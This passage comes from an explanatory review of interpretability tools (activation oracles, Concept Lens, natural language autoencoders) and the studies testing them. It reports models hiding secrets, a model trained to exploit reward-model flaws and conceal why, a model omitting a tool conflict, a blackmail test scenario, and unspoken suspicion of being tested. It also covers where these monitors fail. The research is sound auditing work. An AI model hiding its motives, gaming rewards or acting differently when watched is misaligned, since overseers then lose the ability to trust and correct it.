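Here vᵢ is the copied activation, and the double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ before adding it, which is why Karvonen and colleagues call it norm-matched. For example, if hᵢ is (6, 8) and vᵢ is (40, 30), their lengths are 10 and 50, so the formula shrinks vᵢ to (8, 6) and the sum is (14, 14).

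This rescaling lets one oracle read activations from several layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting for size. The oracle receives only the direction of vᵢ, but this probably loses little useful information, since a transformer's own normalisation also largely discards length.

LIT replaced the verbalizer's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the oracle's own activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. Adding the vectors instead solved the problem.

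### Training on text with known answers

The researchers left the copied model's weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter. With the adapter switched off, the same network acts as the target and produces the activations for training. They used about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting neighbouring text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before these? |
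| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Questions about a chatbot's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |

To predict neighbouring text, the oracle receives activations from one stretch of a web page or conversation and writes the tokens before or after it. This task requires no human labels because the text supplies the answer. The yes/no questions come from seven existing datasets and cover topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The questions about instructions come from LatentQA, where a chatbot might be told to talk like a pirate.

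Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took about 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The variety of the training data mattered as well as the amount. When the team compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each, the one that included neighbouring text gave better results on most tests.

### Finding what fine-tuning put into a model

The secret word test used 20 versions of Gemma, each hiding a different word. The oracle named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens.

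In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received a hidden constraint in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The model had learned to follow the constraint without revealing it. The oracle recovered the constraint in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. A third group of models adapted their answers to the user's gender while denying that they knew it. The oracle identified the gender about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

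The team also used the oracle to find out what fine-tuning had changed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one version's activations from the other's. This removes much of what the two versions share, including the joke. The oracle described the difference, although it had not been trained on such vectors.

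An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of these descriptions and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about. Its average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as with a specialised method that requires tuning for each task, and slightly better than agents with no access to activations. A score of 2 means the agent found the topic but missed that the advice was harmful. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because five of the six models behaved normally on unrelated questions. But the models still gave bad advice on the topic, and the agent would have scored higher if it had noticed this.

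Finally, they rebuilt the shuffled version of Li and colleagues' test with invented people. The oracles for three open models stated the right fact about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The target models' own knowledge of these people was unreliable, which may explain some of the failures. The open models answered over 80 percent of direct questions correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes/no questions.

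### Does the oracle only reread the text?

Most of the training examples reward the oracle for reconstructing nearby text, so it may be especially prone to text inversion, which means answering from reconstructed text. Text inversion cannot explain its score of 21 percent on secret words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points out that without activations the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time. The same limit applies to an oracle that recovers the prompt perfectly, because every target was given the same prompts. The higher score therefore requires information from inside the target.

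The hidden constraints are weaker evidence. The prompt contained the constraint in coded form, so an oracle could in principle recover the coded text and decode it. Some of the secrets could also be found without the activations, by prompting the target. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the researchers got better results by having the target complete a sentence that began "The secret is".

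A secret learned in fine-tuning is also a lasting feature of the model, so an oracle that finds it may still miss what the model works out during a particular task. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this on Qwen3 32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked a necessary measurement. They took 54 neutral phrases from the model's answers, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations of each phrase in both contexts. The tokens were identical, but only one version of the problem could be solved. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

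It also failed to predict the answers to arithmetic problems just before the model wrote them. It suggested 10 and 12 for every problem, even when the answer was −8,369.

The oracle was somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of its explanations were correct and specific, and about 5 percent remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it had been given.

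Jakkli and colleagues also ran a control in which the oracle answered questions without activations. The questions were about topics that Qwen censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has the same knowledge, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship. In the workshop version of their study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), they recommend this control as a standard check.

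In a separate sample, 49 percent of the oracle's answers were too vague or generic to be useful. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the LatentQA training data, whose questions often concern details that are hard to extract from the activations. To make the replacement data, another language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle has to answer it using activations from the first half.

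With this and other changes, including using activations from five layers at once, the score on their own set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They report that the oracle still often invents details, and they expect better results from starting with natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation well enough that it can be rebuilt from the description. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a paper from November 2026, instead feeds activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layer of its oracle.

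Bauer and colleagues also argue that simple accuracy understates how well oracles perform, because Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. When asked whether a user's preference had swayed the model, the original oracle was right only 50 percent of the time. But when the researchers compared a swayed case with an unswayed one, the oracle leaned more towards "Yes" on the swayed case 83 percent of the time. The bias towards "No" doesn't fully explain the earlier failures, since Jakkli and colleagues used the same kind of comparison on a similar test and got only 60 percent.

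### The same training problem as in brain decoding

Nobody can directly label what a person is silently thinking or what a model is hiding. Researchers therefore train decoders on states whose content they know from the stimulus, then apply them to content that the stimulus does not contain:

| Decoder | Trained on | Applied to | How researchers know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story decoder | Heard stories | Silently told stories | Participants told the stories aloud afterwards |
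| Mind captioning | Watched clips | Recalled clips | Researchers chose which clip to recall |
| Activation oracle | Activations from known text | Secrets from fine-tuning | Researchers trained in the secret |

This works only if the two kinds of content produce similar patterns. Imagining a story has to evoke some of the same brain activity as hearing it, and the activations of a model hiding the word "moon" have to resemble those of a model reading about the moon. The successful tests show that this is often true, but each used content the researchers already knew, so they don't measure how often a decoder would miss something nobody had thought to look for.

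A decoder also learns only from what varies in its training data. If a participant worried about the same exam during every training scan, the worry would affect the scans equally whichever story was playing, so the regression would not associate it with any particular words. Oracles have a similar weakness.

### Blind spots for whatever was always there

An oracle trained on the very model under investigation might be expected to read that model best. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. These are the results for models that gave hints and whose fine-tuning included no ordinary conversations:

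| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The scores are much higher than the 21 percent in the original study, partly because the activations came from the target's responses, some of which contained hints. An oracle could therefore have worked out the word from the recovered text. The comparison between oracles still holds, because all three kinds read the same targets. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse instead of giving hints, and the differences between them were smaller.

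The blind spot depends on which word the oracle was trained on. When one target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the leaf model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

A linear probe could still identify the missing word from the oracle's activations near the top of the network, well above chance, although the logit lens often ranked it low there. Bersia and Gaintseva then removed the adapter's changes from one group of layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 raised the missing word's probability the most, which suggests that these layers help keep it out of the answer.

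In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, with two other traits: a preference for Italian food and a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on a model with one of these traits rarely detected that trait but could still detect the other.

They suggest that the oracle learns to ignore anything present in every training example, which also fits the exam case. An activation is roughly the sum of an average vector and a part that varies with the text, and the correct answers in training depend only on the text. If the target model already prefers Italian food during the oracle's training, the oracle would learn to ignore that preference too.

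Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by training each oracle on the original model, before anyone had added a secret. An auditor may have no such version. A trait that emerges gradually during a model's main training has no clear starting point, and an oracle trained on the finished model could miss it. Both experiments used traits that the researchers had trained in strongly, so the size of the effect for weaker or more natural traits is unclear.

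### How confident should a reader be in an answer?

An oracle's answer comes with no sign of how reliable it is. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring confidence on the secret word test, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each method on each oracle in 6,000 trials, which combined 20 words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question.

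The table gives the range across the four oracles. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
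| Probability of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The oracles' written confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. The Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues think this is because chatbots tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. The label probabilities worked better even though they were answers to the same question, so the oracles have some information about their own reliability that their written confidence doesn't reflect.

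Forced choice also made the answers more accurate. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were either empty or generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle still gave the hidden word the highest probability among the 20 candidates. The oracle can therefore extract information from the activations even when its written answer is poor.

However, an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates. The best remaining option is to ask the oracle several times and see whether its answers agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on their own secret word test, where a single answer was right 47 percent of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94 percent, but left only 19 percent of the cases. Agreement would not reveal a blind spot, since an oracle that has learned to ignore a trait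 could miss it every time.

Some questions have a natural list of answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation" or "deployment". The study compared the oracle's scores for the two words and reversed their order in half the questions, in case the oracle favoured the last option.

### Reading out whole phrases

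Sometimes a researcher only wants the name of a concept, but single-token lenses can return only a fragment of a name like "black hole", such as "black". Oracle Lens, from the same work as the Jacobian lens, trains a verbalizer to write short phrases and a reconstructor to turn phrases back into directions in activation space.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that takes less compute. Like the 2023 story decoder, it proposes candidate texts, works out the internal state that goes with each one, and compares it with the recorded state. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B reads about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first infer "black hole". The Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth at layer 24. Concept Lens gives the model this word as a clue, together with the original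 prompt, and lets it complete the phrase.

To score "black hole", the program puts the phrase in front of an unrelated sentence about Paris. It takes the activations from that sentence and subtracts the average for other concepts. The result is a vector for "black hole". The program converts this vector to the layer under study and compares it with the original activation.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts and five models. The Jacobian lens ranked the unstated concept in its top ten results for 36.6 percent of prompts. R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers, did so for 54.5 percent, and Template Lens, which chooses from a fixed list, did so for 21.7 percent. Concept Lens failed mostly because its candidates didn't include the right phrase. When the researchers added it, the phrase reached the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts.

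The prompt is part of the model's input when it proposes candidates, so the model could produce "black hole" from the text alone. Gong and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates fixed and substituting the activation from a prompt about a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the other concept, so the score depends on the activation. They also replaced one concept's direction with the other's while the model was running. The answer matching the new concept entered the model's top ten predictions in 28 to 61 percent of trials, compared with 2 to 5 percent for random directions.

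The public version of Oracle Lens reads only one layer of Qwen3.6 27B, so it could be compared with Concept Lens only at that layer. With ten outputs per prompt, Oracle Lens mentioned the right concept for 2.2 percent of prompts. Concept Lens did so for 1.1 percent with the Jacobian lens and 2.8 percent with R-lens. All three scores are so low because this layer comes just before the ones where concepts become easy to read, so the test is weak evidence about which method is better. The difference in compute is much clearer. Once a lens is available, Concept Lens needs about 0.1 GPU hours to prepare for all 52 layers used, while Gong and colleagues estimate that training Oracle Lens for one layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 GPU hours.

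## Natural language autoencoders, which check a description by rebuilding the activation

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a verbalizer without such answers. The researchers developed the method at Anthropic, which has used it to examine Claude models before release.

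An autoencoder consists of two models, one that compresses its input and one that rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the compressed version is a few paragraphs of English. The first model, the verbalizer, writes the paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the paragraphs alone. If the estimate is close, the paragraphs must contain much of the information in the activation.

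### Training on the reconstruction error

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, in which the activation, rescaled to a suitable length, replaces one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages, totaling fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor processes this text using only the layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map, plus a constant, then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a prediction of the original activation.

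Plain copies of the target fail at this task because they have never received a mid-layer activation as input to their first layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models some initial training. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the summaries. The summaries are guesses about the target's state, because Opus was given only the text.

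After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each. Reinforcement learning then makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the true activations from the new descriptions. Both models are reducing the same loss:

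L = E ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the description that the verbalizer wrote for it, and ĥ(z) is the vector that the reconstructor built from z. E stands for the average over many activations and descriptions. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicted h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

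The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training.

The loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while the FVE went up. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the output in English.

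### The reconstructor as an encoding model

The reconstructor is like a brain decoder's encoding model because it predicts an internal state from text. The penalty that keeps the output in English has much the same function as the story decoder's language prior.

The story decoder searches for a new text for every scan, while the autoencoder does its searching during training. Once trained, the verbalizer writes a description without trying alternatives.

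The two methods also learn the link between text and state from different data. The story decoder's encoding model was trained on known stories and stayed fixed during the search, whereas the reconstructor keeps learning from whatever the verbalizer writes. If the verbalizer always names the wrong king when a text is about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to produce the right activation from the wrong name.

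Horikawa avoided this problem by running DeBERTa itself on each candidate, but that method can only recover the input text. Running the target model on a description such as "the model plans to end the line with rabbit" does not put it into the state described, so a trained reconstructor has to rebuild the activation instead.

### Reading and changing a planned rhyme

Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes ahead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet from that work. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model usually follows it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer described the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of a joke or rhyme.

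To find out whether the model was using this plan, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gives a direction:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They added this direction to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

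The number α sets the strength relative to the length of h. Each reconstruction misses part of the activation, but the two descriptions are nearly identical, so most of the error is probably the same in both and cancels out in the difference. Using the edited reconstruction directly would keep that error.

With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

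Steering with text that contains "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely everywhere, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed something that the choice depended on. The effect is fragile because Opus's preference for even numbers varies with small details of the prompt and did not reappear on Anthropic's public service.

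These experiments support only the parts of the description that the researchers edited. In the rhyme example, the rest of the description included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", although the prompt contained nothing like it.

### Tracing strange behaviour to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model switched to it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

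The model seemed to keep representing the user's real first language as something other than English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is good evidence because the training data provided a check independent of the autoencoder. It also shows an advantage of the autoencoder over an activation oracle, since nobody would have thought to ask whether the model believed the user was Russian. Even if someone had asked, the oracle might have taken the idea from the question itself.

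In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, found a feature for "ends with 91" that was active while the model read the question. Descriptions of the activations at the reported answer mentioned deception, but earlier ones did not, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

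### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they may suspect it without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and the transcript never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer wrote "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

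Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model check the description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description clearly referred to a test. The automatic grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

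The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent in real conversations on Claude's website. The grader flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations.

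Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed what it was likely to believe and checked whether the rate changed too. Rewriting the prompts to look more like real use lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. Adding a vector for test awareness to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations in that experiment, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

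The steering result is more convincing than the prompt-rewriting result. Rewriting a prompt changes the text, so a verbalizer that only recovered the topic and guessed that the prompt came from a benchmark would show the same drop. Steering changes the activations while the prompt stays the same. It shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept when researchers add it to the activations, but not that every mention in an unsteered transcript reflects a suspicion.

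The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. A transcript with 50 readings has 50 chances to count as aware, so the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. On the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, because the sampled tokens usually missed the few sentences where it did so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

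### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

The researchers also tested whether the autoencoder helps find a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such flaws, then trained it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

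An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to this model and inspect its internals. To succeed, it had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, not just the behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the natural language autoencoder and in under 3 percent without it. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few learned features, did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

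At a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, most audits still failed. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help.

Some of the successful descriptions may have come from the verbalizer's memory rather than from the activation. The autoencoder's own training text did not mention the Oxford study, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the study. Li and colleagues showed that verbalizers can answer from their own knowledge, and the audit did not control for this. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the motive was active at a particular token.

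The success is also surprising because activation oracles trained on a model with a hidden trait tend to miss that trait, and training for reconstruction could have the same effect. If a trait adds the same vector to every activation, the reconstructor can store that vector in its constant term, and mentioning the trait in the description doesn't improve the reconstruction. In the audit, the relevant terms appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The motive therefore probably affected some activations more than others, so mentioning it would have helped the reconstructor rebuild them.

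An auditor might avoid the problem by training the autoencoder on an earlier version of the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested four models and found that an autoencoder can usually read lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

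### Do the descriptions add anything to the transcript?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would do well on most of their standard tests. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) designed a test that compares the descriptions with the text itself. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author, either from the text or from descriptions of four to eight of its activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question.

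This result is stronger than LIT's because LIT never beat its text-only control on average. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone. The descriptions revealed something that was in the text but that Qwen had failed to report.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an agent the harder task of predicting how edits to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and tested which edits stopped it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agent made its predictions either from the transcript alone or with help from a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

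None of the three tools improved the predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. This is consistent with the audit, where the useful clue was a single idea that the target had learned. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what the model would do with a different input, and one activation may not contain that information. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tried to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their scores stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the autoencoder did not raise them.

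### How often the descriptions are wrong

The verbalizer's claims about the input text are easy to check, and many are false. For Opus 4.6, about 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 percent of claims that named a person or thing and 24 percent of claims about other details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Many of the story decoder's paraphrases likewise got the theme right but invented details.

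Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm important findings by other methods. These checks cover only claims about the text. Nobody has measured a comparable error rate for claims about what the model is thinking, which matter most in an audit.

Autoencoders for smaller open models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four that Anthropic had released. The source text contradicted or failed to support 93 percent of claims for Qwen2.5 7B, 83 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 76 percent for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. This measure is strict because it also counts correct reports of things the model inferred. For example, a description that correctly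 mentioned the planned "rabbit" would count as unsupported, since the word is not in the prompt.

One might expect training to reduce these errors, because deleting a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Three groups followed the accuracy of claims during training, and none of them found an improvement with the normal warm start:

| | Target models | Final FVE | Accuracy of claims during training |
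|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.6–0.8 | Roughly unchanged |
| Robustness study, summer 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | Fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B | About 0.75 | Fell |

The robustness study used Anthropic's published code but only 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the original setup. It limited descriptions to 150 tokens, and its judge gave partial credit for claims that were nearly right, so its percentages can't be compared with those for Opus 4.6. The difference in direction may come from the size of the models, the amount of data or the judges, but no study has varied these one at a time. In all three cases, a rising FVE did not mean more accurate claims.

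The descriptions did become more useful in other ways. Lek and colleagues had a separate model answer questions about a text using only its description, or only the description of a closely related text with a different right answer. The advantage of the correct description roughly doubled during training. An autoencoder's descriptions can therefore become more informative about a text even as they include more invented details.

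### Chalnev's version and its guesses about context

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. Chalnev trained small adapters on Qwen3 8B rather than whole copies of the model. The warm start used about 50,000 examples, which involved either questions about a chatbot's instructions or predicting neighbouring text. It did not use summaries from Claude.

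Chalnev found the outputs often plausible, but judged them to be mostly guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation. When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. On arithmetic problems it mostly offered numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of the answer every time for problems of medium difficulty, so the activations contained information that the verbalizer left out.

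Even so, when a description's reconstruction was compared with 1,000 activations, it was closest to the correct one 95.7 percent of the time. Confusing apples with marbles makes little difference to this test as long as no other text in the set is about a girl giving things away.

Chalnev's verdict does not apply directly to the Claude autoencoders. It came from an early experiment with a small model, descriptions of at most 128 tokens and a warm start that rewarded guessing nearby words. Anthropic's warm start focused on the features that matter for the next prediction, which at least points the verbalizer towards the model's expectations. But both versions use the same kind of reward, which does not distinguish a report of the model's state from a good guess about its input.

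### Why false details survive

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how much the reconstructor responds to a false claim. The experiment used Anthropic's autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B and treated the verbalizer's original description as true. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the original description with descriptions of other conversations, and with copies of the original in which another model had falsified one claim. One edit changed a user's interest from trademark law to copyright law.

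The original description gave a better reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It gave a better reconstruction than copies of itself containing one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations in this part of the test, that result is statistically compatible with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The reconstructor's prediction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. One false claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Training to reduce this error would therefore discourage harmless rewording more than false claims.

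*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions of Qwen's activations. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 percent of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses claims that matter. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when content words were masked, so it seems to depend on the description's general subject.

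The robustness study also tested an autoencoder whose training began with false summaries. The researchers told Claude to make every statement in the summaries untrue, then trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on them as usual. The finished autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7 percent of its claims were plausible. Claude had still quoted the last words of each text correctly, which may explain part of the result. Another autoencoder, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, reached 0.67.

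Training removes useless text. In one run, every summary initially ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A fixed sentence takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information about the activation. But an invented detail that varies with the subject can still help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

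This raises the worry that the two models develop a private code. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings, where false words consistently stood for something else. These codes stopped working when a separately trained reconstructor read the descriptions. The large autoencoders show little sign of a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their paragraphs and translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. The invented details seem to be false statements in ordinary English.

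Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation faithfully. The evidence supports claims about the input. It is less decisive for claims such as "the model plans to rhyme with rabbit", which Denamganaï and Dingeto did not test. The steering experiments provide direct evidence for a few of those claims, one case at a time.

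### Changing what training rewards

The simplest remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a language model compared the description with the text, rewarded claims it could confirm and penalised claims it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive. The language model also cannot check claims about the studied model's thinking, because nothing in the text confirms or refutes them.

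Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction, pointing out that predicting a single vector fails to reward some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says it points left or right. The average of left and right is zero, and so is the average of all four directions, so the best single prediction is the same with or without the description, and the description earns no reward.

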